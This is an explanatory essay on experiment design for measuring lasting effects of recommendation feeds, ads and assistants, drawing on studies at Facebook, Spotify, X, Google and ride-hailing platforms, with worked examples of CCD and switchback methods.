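
The longest experiment of this kind began in 2013 at Facebook, which randomly assigns 0.5% of its users to a group that gets no ads in the main feed. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues studied this group in 2022 for *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2025). Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns Facebook. In slides about the study, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that platforms keep such groups to measure the combined long-term effect of many experiments.

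The researchers surveyed 53,083 users in 13 countries and offered each a random amount between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month. They told users that some of those who accepted would really be paid. From the answers, they estimated that half of the users without ads would refuse $31.95 and half of those with ads would refuse $31.04. The difference of about 90 cents was not statistically significant, and the study would probably have detected a difference of $3.18 or more. Users with ads did spend 9.4% less time on Facebook.

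After years of seeing ads, users valued Facebook about as much as users who saw none. This doesn't show whether the ads changed what people like. Ads could have given millions of people a taste for expensive trainers without affecting how much they would pay to keep Facebook.

The experiment also had no post-period. One group was still seeing ads during the survey and the other wasn't, so the 9.4% may be entirely an effect of seeing ads at the time, rather than of having seen them for years. Facebook could test this by showing ads to a random part of the no-ads group for one day and comparing them with people who have seen ads for years, as in a CCD experiment.

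Facebook assigns people to a group when they join, so people in the no-ads group should never have seen an ad in their feed, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues write. But at least half of the users surveyed had joined more than 11 years earlier, before the experiment began, so some of them may have seen ads before 2013.

### Podcasts on Spotify

An experiment at Spotify suggests that some of a feed's effects on people disappear quickly once the feed stops. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues studied 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify. For two weeks in 2019, all saw a row of ten recommended podcasts on the app's home screen. The treatment group's recommendations were based on the music they listened to, while the control group saw the most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country.

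Users with personalized recommendations played 28.9% more podcasts. They also played 10.5% more podcasts from other parts of the app, such as the search page, where the recommendations were the same for both groups. This second increase could reflect a new interest in podcasts, or people may have searched for a programme they had noticed on the home screen.

Holtz and colleagues followed the users for another eleven weeks and found that the differences shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared. They conclude that users go back to their usual listening once personalized recommendations stop.

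The treatment was weak, though. It lasted two weeks, and the row disappeared as soon as someone played or followed a podcast. The number of podcasts on the home screen also varied considerably in the following months. If Spotify showed few podcasts in June, a user who had developed a taste for them would have had fewer chances to act on it. The control group also got podcast recommendations, so the experiment can't show whether recommending podcasts at all had a lasting effect. Holtz and colleagues say that long-term exposure may have different effects.

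### Switching X's algorithm on and off

An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests that some effects can be much harder to undo. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) recruited American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. They worked independently of X. Surveys before and after the experiment were completed by 4,965 people.

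At the start, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers assigned feeds at random within both groups, so they could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for 1,206 people and of switching it off for 3,759. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers in the first four rows mean a move in a conservative or pro-Kremlin direction.

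| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| All attitudes to policy and current news | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |

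The effects of switching the algorithm on were all statistically significant except the one on partisanship, and none of the effects of switching it off were. For the combined measure of attitudes, the 95% confidence interval for switching on runs from 0.04 to 0.21. These effects are modest but not trivial. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm described the Trump investigations as unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who didn't switch.

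Too little data does not by itself explain why the study found no effect of switching off, because that comparison had about three times as many people. The published *p*-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 for the combined measure. If switching off had reversed an effect of 0.12, the researchers would almost certainly have noticed.

About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers could check this for people who installed a browser extension, and 89% of them were using the right feed. Adjusting for those who didn't comply barely changed the estimates.

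Gauthier and colleagues report that about 21.8% of participants dropped out, with almost identical rates for the two assigned feeds. Of the 6,043 people who finished the first survey, 17.8% didn't finish the second, so the higher figure may include people who left during the first survey, after random assignment. People who had to switch feeds dropped out slightly more often than people who didn't (22.7% against 20.9%). The researchers also calculated how much the results could change if the people who dropped out had been unusual, and concluded that dropout didn't explain the results.

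### Why switching off did nothing

Gauthier and colleagues think followed accounts explain much of the difference. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed showed more conservative posts, more posts from political activists, and fewer from news organizations. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in their chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off mostly kept following the same accounts, so they continued to see posts from many of the same people.

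If this is right, some of the persistence comes from the account settings rather than from a change in the person. The experimenters could test this by restoring the original list of followed accounts for a random half of the people who had tried the algorithm. If their attitudes then drifted back, that would suggest the newly followed accounts had been sustaining the effect. If they didn't, the algorithm would have changed people in a way that no longer depended on what they saw.

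Another possible explanation is that the two groups differed from the start. The researchers assigned the new feeds at random, but people had chosen their original feeds themselves. Those who had gone to the trouble of choosing the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in serious news, and perhaps they would have reacted differently to any change. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern after reweighting the groups to match on recorded characteristics, but they acknowledge that the groups may differ in other ways, such as how much they like to be in control.

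The experiment also never switched the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. A post-period in which everyone who began on the chronological feed went back to it for another seven weeks would have tested persistence directly. Instead, the evidence that the attitudes last comes from comparing different groups of people.

### The 2020 Meta study

These results affect how to interpret a larger study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Academics working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. The switch substantially changed the political content these users saw and reduced their time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

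The Meta study only tested switching the algorithm off, and doing so on X had no detectable effect either. Many of the users had presumably had an algorithmic feed for years. If it had already influenced their attitudes and their choice of accounts, three months without it may not have been enough to undo this. So Meta's algorithms may still influence people's politics, even though the study detected no effect.

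Suppose a feed has moved everyone's attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations, and that half of this shift would fade in two years without the feed. After three months, people who switch it off will have lost about 8% of the shift, or 0.01 standard deviations. Even an experiment much larger than the one on X would detect no effect from the feed.

Gauthier and colleagues point out that experiments in which people stopped using Facebook did find political effects. One in 2018 reduced polarization. Another, in 2020, reduced reported support for Trump, although the result didn't meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving Facebook removes posts from followed accounts, which fits the explanation above. But it also removes everything else on Facebook, so these experiments are weak evidence about the algorithm.

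None of this shows that Meta's algorithms changed people's attitudes. X in 2023 was a different platform with a different owner, and its algorithm favoured conservative posts. The 2020 result is consistent with Meta's algorithms having either no influence or a lasting one.

In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues also objected that Meta had changed its standard feed during the study, so the control group didn't get the algorithm that Facebook users had before the election. If the temporary version put stricter limits on what it promoted, replacing it with a chronological feed might have had less effect than replacing the normal version.

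A change like this doesn't spoil the random assignment. Both groups lived through the same election, and the comparison still gives the effect of switching from the standard feed, as it was during the study, to a chronological one. It does limit how far the result applies to the algorithm at other times.

### Earlier exposure

A holdout can't undo the effects of what people saw before it started. When the news app freezes its feed in January, readers in both groups may already have used the adaptive feed for years. Suppose the feed created most of their interest in politics during that time, and the interest lasts. Both groups will still have it in June, so the difference between them will show only what the adaptive feed added after January. An experiment that finds no difference may have started too late to detect the feed's effect.

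Switching the system on for people who have never had it avoids this problem. The app could assign new readers to one of the two feeds when they sign up, as Facebook does with its ad holdout. But new readers may have spent years on other apps, and they may respond differently from people who joined long ago. The results would also take years if preferences change slowly.

### Dropouts and lost identifiers

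The longer an experiment lasts, the more people leave, and the treatment may affect who does. Suppose the adaptive feed changes nobody's preferences, and that readers in both groups would pick political video from the common menu 28% of the time. But all those political videos annoy some readers. One in ten stops using the adaptive feed, and these readers would have picked political video only 10% of the time. The average among those who stay is then 30%:

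(28% − 0.1 × 10%) ÷ 0.9 = 30%

The feed would appear to have made readers 2 points more interested in politics, even though it had only driven away some of the least interested. The app could avoid this error by emailing the menu to everyone it originally assigned, including those who have left.

Dropouts can also hide harm. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) uses real click records from 41,768 users to simulate a streaming service that adds more ads. In the simulation, people clicked more at first, then got used to the ads, while some left because of them. A test of the first week found a gain of 0.32 clicks. The estimated long-run effect among the remaining users was 0.02, but the total effect was −0.70 after including the clicks lost because people had left.

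Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this problem in Facebook's holdout. If ads drive people away, the users who dislike them most would be missing from the survey. Users with ads had been on Facebook slightly longer on average than users without them, and the medians differed by only 11 days. This is reassuring, though similar lengths of membership don't prove that the same kinds of people stayed in both groups.

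Experiments that rely on cookies can lose track of people who are still using the product. If 10% of the news app's readers deleted their cookies each month, only 53% would still have their original cookie after six months. If the app treated the rest as new readers and assigned them at random again, about 23% of each group in June would have started in the other group. This would make the groups more alike and shrink the measured effect. Keeping only the original cookies would avoid the mixing, but people who never delete their cookies may not be typical. LinkedIn's experiment avoided the problem by using member accounts, since people have to log in.

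Companies also reuse their groups across experiments. At the time of the podcast experiment, Spotify sorted its users into 10,000 fixed buckets and assigned whole buckets to treatments, so people in the same bucket had been through the same earlier experiments. Holtz and colleagues accounted for this in their uncertainty estimates. But with only 86 treatment buckets and 94 control buckets, the effects of earlier experiments might not cancel out as well as they would if hundreds of thousands of people had been assigned individually.

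### A treatment that keeps changing

The treatment rarely stays the same during a long experiment. Facebook's ads changed between 2013 and 2022, and the holdout measures the combined effect of everything shown over that period. The news app's engineers may adjust the ranking software every week. If they removed the most sensational videos in April, the difference between the groups in June would partly reflect the feed as it was before the change. Gauthier and colleagues point out that outside researchers may not know about such changes.

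Freezing the software would help, but a feed that adapts to its readers would still change. The company could instead start a new group on the adaptive feed every month. If the January group had changed by 2 points after three months and the April group had changed by 5 after the same length of time, either the feed's influence had grown or readers were easier to influence closer to the election.

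## How can change in the user be separated from the system's learning about that user?

A personalized feed may change people while it learns about them. A CCD experiment, which compares long-treated users with users treated for one day, measures the combined effect of both processes. If the news app's long-treated readers click on more political videos, they may have become more interested in politics, or the app may have got better at finding the political videos they would always have liked.

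Researchers with access to Google's ad experiments have proposed three variants of the CCD design to separate the two.

### Three parts of the total effect

The variants use a model in which a person's actions depend on the system state and the person's preferences. The system state is everything the system shows the person at that moment, including the layout and the recommendations. On a personalized system, it depends on a record of the person's past actions. Preferences are everything about the person that affects their actions, including habits and knowledge.

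Suppose the news app adds moving previews to political videos in January. The feed was already personalized and stays that way. On 30 June, the previews can raise clicks on political videos in three ways. The movement catches readers' eyes that day. Six months of previews may have made readers more interested in politics. And because the software recorded their earlier clicks, it now recommends more political videos to them.

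Let *Y*(*a*, *b*, *c*) be the average share of clicks that go to political videos that day, where *a* is the design readers see that day, *b* is the design under which the software collected their records, and *c* is the design readers have had since January. Each of *a*, *b* and *c* is 1 for the new design and 0 for the old one.

| | Design today | Records come from | Readers have had | Political clicks |
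|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Y*(0, 0, 0) | Old | Old design | Old design | 20% |
| *Y*(1, 0, 0) | New | Old design | Old design | 25% |
| *Y*(1, 0, 1) | New | Old design | New design | 27% |
| *Y*(1, 1, 1) | New | New design | New design | 33% |

The total effect is *Y*(1, 1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0, 0), or 13 points. It has three parts:

- **Direct effect:** *Y*(1, 0, 0) − *Y*(0, 0, 0) = 5 points
- **User learning effect:** *Y*(1, 0, 1) − *Y*(1, 0, 0) = 2 points
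- **Personalization effect:** *Y*(1, 1, 1) − *Y*(1, 0, 1) = 6 points

A long A/B test compares the 33% with the 20%, so it measures only the total effect, 13 points. A CCD experiment adds the one-day group, at 25%, which shows that the direct effect is 5 points. The remaining 8 points combine the effects of user learning and personalization, so attributing all 8 to a change in readers would overestimate that change fourfold. Separating the two effects requires the 27% figure, which neither experiment measures because neither has any readers in that situation.

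### A change in users that never happened

Suppose a streaming service starts adding a badge to award-winning films. It hopes users will gradually learn that it recommends good films, and so watch more of what it recommends. Users' preferences stay the same throughout. When the service recommends Film A, which has won an award, users watch it 5% of the time without the badge and 20% of the time with it. When it recommends Film B, which has not won an award, they watch it 10% of the time with or without the badge system.

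After a few months of badges, the long-treated users' records show that they often watch film A, so the software recommends it to them. The one-day users' records come from a time without badges, when film B did better, so the software recommends film B to them. The long-treated users watch their recommendation 20% of the time, and the one-day users watch theirs 10% of the time. The service would conclude that users had learned to trust it and that this trust had raised the watch rate by 10 points. But if it had recommended film A to both groups that day, both would have watched the film 20% of the time.

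All 10 points are a personalization effect. Even the direct effect is zero, because a badge on film A makes no difference to someone looking at film B.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose a video app rewrites its titles to be more sensational and measures how many recommended videos people finish. People open more of the sensational videos but rarely finish them. The software records what they open and recommends more videos like these, so users who have had the new titles for a long time finish fewer recommended videos than users who have had them for one day. People seem to be losing interest, even though they would react to any given video just as they did before.

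### Evidence from Google's ads

The same researchers checked whether this happens in practice in several CCD studies of an ad recommendation system at Google. In each study they measured user learning twice, first with personalization on as usual and then with the system ignoring users' past behavior when it chose their ads. Because users had a little longer to change before the second measurement, the researchers adjusted the first one using learning curves from earlier studies. Any remaining difference should be the error due to personalization.

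The error grew with the imbalance in personalization and had the same sign. This imbalance is how much the records of long-treated and one-day users differed in the information they provided to the system. Together, these results are good evidence that the problem affects real systems. Its severity elsewhere is harder to judge because the measure of imbalance is proprietary, and a system that recommends ads may rely on people's histories much less than a video feed does.

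### CCD-Switch

To find the missing 27%, the news app needs readers who have had previews since January but whose recommendations look as if they hadn't. CCD-Switch adds a group like this. Suppose Anna and Ben clicked on mostly the same videos last year. Anna joins the new group and gets previews for six months, while Ben stays in the pool that normally gets the old design. The software then uses Ben's record to choose Anna's recommendations.

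The experimenters make two comparisons:

- User learning effect = Anna's group − one-day group = 27 − 25 = 2 points
- Personalization effect = long-treated group − Anna's group = 33 − 27 = 6 points

This works only if Ben's record is a good stand-in for the one Anna would have had under the old design, which doesn't exist. The bias is the average difference between what people like Anna do with a borrowed record and what they would have done with their own hypothetical one. If Ben's recommendations suit Anna badly and her group's figure drops to 26%, the user learning effect comes out as 1 point and the personalization effect as 7. The total is still right, because the error raises one part by as much as it lowers the other.

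With more readers to choose from, the app can find closer matches, or it can average the records of several similar people. But two people who were alike in December may have little in common by June, especially if one of them has had a baby. The app could estimate the effect of such mismatches by swapping records between similar readers who all have the old design. Any resulting change in their clicks must come from the mismatch, since the design is the same.

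### CCD-Freeze

CCD-Freeze is easier to build. The new group gets the previews, but the software stops updating its members' records when the experiment starts. The comparisons are the same as in CCD-Switch, with this group in place of Anna's. The bias now depends on how far people's frozen records differ from the records they would have built up under the old design.

An election makes this difference large. By June, the one-day readers' records contain half a year of growing interest in politics, regardless of any effect from the previews. The frozen group's records still date from January, so the software recommends fewer political videos to that group. If its figure drops from 27% to 24%, the user learning effect is measured as −1 point, and the previews appear to have put readers off politics. CCD-Freeze is therefore least reliable when outside events are changing preferences, which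 is when someone would want to tell tracking from causing.

The app could largely avoid this problem by also using January records for the one-day group on the day of the comparison. Both groups would then get equally outdated recommendations, and random assignment would make them comparable. The personalization effect would still be hard to interpret, because the long-treated group's records would include the election.

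The researchers who proposed the designs prefer CCD-Switch for large experiments in which people's behaviour drifts a lot, and CCD-Freeze where records are hard to swap and old ones stay accurate. Both designs give some users worse recommendations for months. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports that in randomized experiments at the online retailer Wayfair, personalization led to 10% fewer returns and made customers 2.3% more likely to buy again. A company therefore has a reason to keep the affected groups small, which makes the results noisier. Poor recommendations may also cause more people to drop out.

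### Clustered-CCD

In a Clustered-CCD experiment, the company sorts users into fixed clusters and personalizes recommendations for each cluster instead of each person. Every cluster contains both users treated for a long time and users treated for one day. Since both groups in a cluster get the same recommendations, the ordinary CCD comparison should give the user learning effect without an extra group.

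A user's own clicks still affect the cluster's recommendations, which introduces some bias. In a cluster of one person, the bias would be the entire personalization effect, as in an ordinary CCD experiment, but in a cluster of a thousand it should be tiny. The software can reduce it further by ignoring each person's own clicks when choosing their recommendations. Some bias remains, because Anna's clicks affect what Ben sees, and Ben's clicks then affect what Anna sees.

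The company has to form the clusters without regard to who gets the treatment, and it can't update them during the experiment. Otherwise, people who click on previews might end up in the same clusters, and the two groups would again get different recommendations.

Recommendations for a cluster usually suit each person less well than individual ones, though they may be better for people who have hardly clicked on anything. The design also can't measure the personalization effect or the total effect, so the company would need a separate A/B test for those.

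The design also assumes that a change in users has the same effect on their behaviour whatever the system shows them. That may often be false. Suppose users once clicked on 30% of the political videos they saw, and now click on 50%. The change adds 0.4 clicks a day if the feed shows them two political videos a day, and 1.6 if it shows them eight.

This also complicates the three-part formula. Suppose records from the old design lead the feed to show two political videos a day, and records from the new design lead it to show eight. The formula measures user learning with the old records, which gives an effect of 0.4 clicks, while the new records would give 1.6. The formula counts the other 1.2 clicks as personalization, although they happen only when both the user and the feed have changed. The three parts always add up to the total, but a small user learning effect doesn't prove that users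 have changed only slightly.

### Two simulations

The researchers tested the designs on a simulated film service with 4,000 users in four clusters with similar tastes. On average, users watched 25% of the films the service recommended, whether award-winning or not. A badge raised the chance of watching an award-winning film by 50 percentage points. No user's preferences changed over the 50 rounds.

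The ordinary CCD experiment nevertheless found a positive user learning effect. The three new designs correctly found roughly none. A CCD experiment without personalization also found roughly none, but its users watched fewer films. Clustered-CCD overestimated the direct effect because the treated users' clicks led the software to recommend more award-winning films to everyone in their cluster, so even the one-day users saw badges more often.

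The simulated conditions were rather favorable to the new designs. Tastes stayed constant, so CCD-Freeze could rely on old records, and CCD-Switch borrowed records only from users in the same cluster. A simulated election would have been a harder test.

A second simulation shows why the two effects are worth separating even for someone who only wants to predict the total. Here the user learning effect eventually lowers the outcome by 3 units, while the personalization effect raises it by 1 unit but builds up three times as fast. Both follow the exponential curve that Hohnhold and colleagues used for ads. Without noise, the curves give these values:

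| Days since the change | 7 | 14 | 40 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User learning effect | −0.48 | −0.89 | −1.90 | −3 |
| Personalization effect | +0.41 | +0.65 | +0.95 | +1 |
| Sum, which an ordinary CCD experiment measures | −0.07 | −0.24 | −0.95 | −2 |

After a week, the two effects nearly cancel out, so an ordinary CCD experiment would show almost no effect. But experimenters who measure them separately can fit a curve to each. With 40 days of data, the researchers estimated the final effects quite accurately, even though user learning had reached less than two thirds of its final size. Shorter experiments gave much worse estimates of user learning.

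### When personalization changes people

A more basic limitation of CCD-Switch and CCD-Freeze is that they assume users' preferences depend on how long they have had the new design, but not on what its personalization showed them. On a feed, the recommendations themselves may be what changes users' preferences.

In the earlier causing model, readers want 20% political video at first and move halfway each month towards a feed that stays 5 points ahead of them. Suppose the 5 extra points are the treatment, and the control group gets a personalized feed that shows readers just what they want, so they stay at 20%. The table shows what happens to the treated readers if the software keeps updating their records and if it stops in January.

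| Months since the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted, with updated records | 20 | 22.5 | 25 | 27.5 | 30 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Wanted, with January records | 20 | 22.5 | 23.8 | 24.4 | 24.7 | 24.8 | 24.9 |

With January records, the feed keeps showing 25%, and readers level off just below that. CCD-Freeze would measure a change of about 5 points in readers. The real feed changes them by 15 points because it raises its target every time they move. CCD-Switch would also measure about 5 points, since the borrowed records come from readers who still want 20%. Both designs would attribute the other 10 points to the personalization effect, though they are a real change in what people want.

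This matters even more if adaptation itself is the treatment, as in the comparison between the adaptive feed and January's mix of topics. If the software stopped updating readers' records, the feed would stop adapting to them, leaving little to test.

It is safer to let the feed adapt normally for six months and then hold a one-day post-period on 30 June, when all the groups get the same feed with no personalization. Users then get poor recommendations for one day instead of six months. The researchers took their second measurement of Google's ads in roughly this way.

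The app could still include a group with January records and show it the same feed on 30 June. In the example, readers with updated records would be 15 points above the control group, and those with January records about 5 points above it. So roughly 5 points would come from the extra political videos alone and 10 from the feed repeatedly adapting to readers it had already changed. None of the three new designs can separate these two effects on its own.

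The Google researchers tried different personalization settings during the months when users were getting used to the ads, and their measurements without personalization came out similar. Personalizing those ads therefore doesn't seem to have changed users much. That is reassuring about the ad studies, but a feed that shows someone political commentary for hours every evening may well be different.

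All these comparisons become harder to interpret if the company retrains its software on both groups' data during the experiment. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) calls this problem symbiosis bias. Groups can also affect each other without retraining. For example, a search engine might rank products by click rates calculated from all shoppers, as Musgrave, Han and Gupta (2023) describe in *Measuring Service-Level Learning Effects in Search Via Query-Randomized Experiments*.

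### User learning is broader than preference

Even a perfect estimate of user learning wouldn't show that people's tastes had changed. The streaming service hoped its users would learn that its recommendations were good. If they had, they would have watched more of the recommended films without liking any kind of film more than before.

Habit also counts as user learning. Sadeghi and colleagues associate user learning mainly with novelty, an interest in new technology that wears off, and with primacy, in which people engage more over time. When an experiment at Microsoft shows significant user learning, they usually recommend running it longer so the effect can settle. Temporary curiosity fades in that time, but a habit of tapping the top video could last for years.

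In the example with the moving previews, the user learning effect was 2 points. Readers may have become more interested in politics or found out which commentators are funny. A week before the comparison, the app could give a random half of the one-day group a short guide to the commentators, with samples of their videos. If this closed the gap with the long-treated readers, information would be the more likely explanation. As with the common menu, putting the videos in random order would help rule out habit.

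### Later experiments

Some later work makes the CCD comparison more precise without separating its two parts. Simionato and colleagues compare newcomers with people who started on each earlier day, not just the first. They combine these comparisons, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In 100 simulations, the resulting confidence intervals were half as wide as those from an ordinary CCD experiment.

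But they define user learning as the treatment's effect on people who have had it for some time minus its effect on people on their first day. On a personalized service, that difference includes whatever the software has learned in the meantime. Experimenters would then get a more precise estimate of the combined effect of changes in users and in the software, and might trust it too much as a measure of change in users.

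An experiment at Google DeepMind comes closer to separating the two for AI assistants. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with an assistant about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. They randomly assigned each person to an assistant that remembered nothing between sessions, one that received summaries of that person's earlier conversations, or one that received a summary of a survey the person had filled in beforehand.

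Participants felt closer to the assistant with each session, and the increase didn't differ significantly between the three groups. One group's assistant had no memory from one day to the next, so accumulated knowledge of the participants can't explain the increase in that group. Something about the participants or the sessions must have changed. The topic was different each day, and people were getting used to the daily questionnaire. Every participant used an assistant, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase the conversations caused.

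Memory may have affected how much people revealed about themselves. The researchers' count of personal disclosures rose by about 0.16 per session with the assistant that had no memory, and by about 0.25 with the one that remembered earlier conversations. This result was exploratory and not corrected for the many outcomes they tested. If it is real, people may have become more willing to confide in an assistant that remembered them, or the assistant may have drawn more out of them by bringing up what they had said the day before. Akbulut and colleagues could have tested this by giving everyone the assistant without a memory on a sixth day. If those used to being remembered had still revealed more, that would have pointed to a change in them.

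## What can switchback experiments show?

Holdouts and CCD experiments give different people different treatments at the same time, so their results can be wrong when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome (interference). A switchback experiment avoids this by giving everyone the same treatment at any one time and turning it on and off at random times.

### Treating a whole market at once

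Marketplaces have the most obvious need for this design, because their users compete with each other. *Why do you need Switchback for experimentation* (2026), by an engineer at the ride-hailing company Cabify, describes an A/B test of a new message about long waiting times. The test could show whether the message changed how many people requested a ride, but not how it affected the share of rides that went ahead, because both groups were using the same cars.

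Suppose 100 cars serve two groups of 100 riders. 50 riders in the control group, who see an old message, request a ride, as do 70 in the treatment group, who see a new one. The 120 requests compete for the same 100 cars, so about 83% succeed in each group, and the A/B test finds no difference in the success rate. But if everyone had seen the old message, all 100 requests would have succeeded, whereas if everyone had seen the new one, only 71% of 140 requests would have. Switching all the riders back and forth between the two messages would reveal this difference.

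The news app may have a similar problem. Readers send each other videos, and video makers will probably produce more about politics if half their audience keeps clicking on it. Readers with the frozen feed then come across somewhat more political content too, which shrinks the difference between the groups.

The design is much older than ride-hailing. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) cites studies from 1938 and 1941 in which researchers alternated the diets of dairy cows to see how diet affected milk yield. Some cows give far more milk than others, so comparing each cow with itself is more precise than comparing different cows.

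### Coin tosses and carryover

*Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) divides an experiment into *T* periods, such as the 336 hours in two weeks. The experimenters choose some of these periods in advance, toss a coin at the start of each chosen period, and keep the resulting treatment until the next toss.

The main difficulty is carryover, an effect of past treatment on present outcomes. Hu and Wager give the example of two rules for assigning drivers to riders. A greedy rule always sends the nearest driver, while a more careful rule keeps drivers free in places where riders will soon need them. After a switch, the greedy rule does unusually well for a while because the careful rule has left drivers well placed, whereas the careful rule has to start with drivers that the greedy rule left badly placed. An analyst who ignored carryover would therefore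 underestimate the benefits of the careful rule.

Bojinov and colleagues assume that carryover lasts at most *m* periods. The effect of surge pricing, for example, typically disappears after an hour or two. They want to know what would happen if the treatment were always on rather than always off, so they use only periods in which the treatment has been the same for long enough. Let *A*(*t*) be 1 if the treatment was on in period *t* and in all of the *m* periods before it, and 0 otherwise. Let *B*(*t*) be the same for periods when the treatment was off. If *Y*(*t*) is the outcome, the estimate is the average, over all periods after the first *m*, of:

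*Y*(*t*) × *A*(*t*) ÷ Pr(*A*(*t*) = 1) − *Y*(*t*) × *B*(*t*) ÷ Pr(*B*(*t*) = 1)

Suppose *m* is 1, the experimenters toss a coin in each of four periods, and the treatment is on, on, off, off. Period 3 doesn't count, because the treatment had only just gone off. Period 2 counts as treated and period 4 as untreated. Each had a one-in-four chance of counting that way, so each gets a weight of 4. If the outcomes were 12 in period 2 and 9 in period 4, the estimate is (4 × 12 − 4 × 9) ÷ 3 = 4. The result of such a short experiment is mostly luck, but the average over all possible coin tosses equals the true effect if carryover ends within *m* periods.

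If the experimenters toss the coin too often, the treatment rarely stays the same for long enough, but if they toss it too rarely, they have few independent observations. Bojinov and colleagues worked out that the worst-case error is smallest when the experimenters toss a fair coin every *m* periods, except that the first and last blocks each last 2*m* periods. With 12 periods and *m* = 2, they would toss it at the start of periods 1, 5, 7 and 9. In a simulation with 120 periods and *m* = 2, tossing the coin every period increased the worst-case squared error by about 26%, while tossing it every three periods increased it by 4%.

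Some companies alternate between the two treatments. Hu (2026), in *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks*, points out that a platform switching every hour would give the 8–9 a.m. rush the same treatment every day. Cabify avoids this by using blocks of 53 minutes, a prime number. Hu proposes drawing the length of each run at random, which reduces the worst-case squared error in long experiments by at least 32% compared with standard coin-toss designs.

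### Finding out how long carryover lasts

If experimenters overestimate how long carryover lasts, their estimate of the effect is still right on average, but noisier. If they underestimate it, the estimate is biased. In one of Bojinov and colleagues' simulations, carryover lasted two periods and the true effect was 3. When they assumed only one period, their estimates averaged 2.

They suggest finding *m* by running two experiments, either in two comparable places or at two well-separated times. The first experiment assumes that carryover lasts *p*₁ periods, and the second assumes a longer time, *p*₂. If carryover really ends within *p*₁ periods, both experiments estimate the same effect. The experimenters therefore calculate:

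|estimate 1 − estimate 2| ÷ √(variance 1 + variance 2)

A large value is evidence that carryover lasts longer than *p*₁ periods.

The procedure needs a lot of data. In simulated experiments where carryover lasted two periods, Bojinov and colleagues tested whether it lasted no more than one. The *p*-value was 0.35 with 120 periods, 0.16 with 1,020 and 0.04 with 2,010. They recommend making an experiment more than 100 times as long as the assumed carryover, which for surge pricing means about eight days.

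### Carryover that fades

Carryover may also fade gradually without ever ending. Hu and Wager assume that the effect of a past treatment shrinks by a constant factor each period, so after *k* periods it is proportional to *e*^(−*k*/*t*mix), where *t*mix is the mixing time. They study how quickly the error shrinks as an experiment gets longer.

Without carryover, the error is proportional to *T*^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as long. With carryover, the error of a simple comparison of on and off periods shrinks no faster than *T*^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as long. Longer blocks reduce the bias but leave fewer coin tosses. With blocks of length *l*, the bias is roughly proportional to 1/*l* and the variance to *l*/*T*. The error is smallest when the squared bias, 1/*l*², is about as large as the variance. Then *l* is proportional to *T*^(1/3), and the error to *T*^(−1/3).

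Experimenters can do better by discarding a burn-in period at the start of each block. The remaining bias falls exponentially with the length of the burn-in, so the burn-in only has to grow with the logarithm of *T*. Hu and Wager suggest a burn-in of (*t*mix/2) × ln *T*. The error is then proportional to √(ln *T*/*T*), which is nearly as good as having no carryover.

This works if the treatment has about the same effect in the discarded periods as in the others. If it doesn't, Hu and Wager keep the beginnings of blocks where the coin gives the same result as in the previous block, because the treatment doesn't change there. This happens about half the time, so they give these beginnings double weight to make up for the ones they discard.

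### When carryover is the effect

With all these methods, experimenters treat carryover as a nuisance to avoid or wait out. But a lasting change in preferences is a form of carryover. If a feed gets someone interested in politics in March and the interest lasts until June, the March treatment is still affecting the June outcome.

Suppose the adaptive feed raises readers' interest in politics by *g* each day it is on, starting the next day, and that this added interest has a half-life of 30 days. Let *P*(*t*) be the added interest on day *t*, and let *W*(*t*) be 1 if the adaptive feed is on that day and 0 if the frozen feed is. Then:

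*P*(*t* + 1) = *r* × *P*(*t*) + *g* × *W*(*t*), with *r* = 2^(−1/30) ≈ 0.977

Suppose also that the feed affects clicks only through this preference. If the adaptive feed is always on, *P* rises until the daily gain, *g*, equals the daily loss, (1 − *r*) × *P*. It therefore levels off at *g* ÷ (1 − *r*), or about 44*g*. If the adaptive feed is always off, *P* stays at zero.

Now suppose the app tosses a coin every morning to choose the feed for all its readers. Today's clicks depend on earlier tosses, which are independent of today's toss. On average, readers are therefore equally interested in politics on on-days and off-days, so the expected difference in clicks is exactly zero. Running the experiment for longer would only strengthen the false conclusion that the feed doesn't affect readers' interest in politics.

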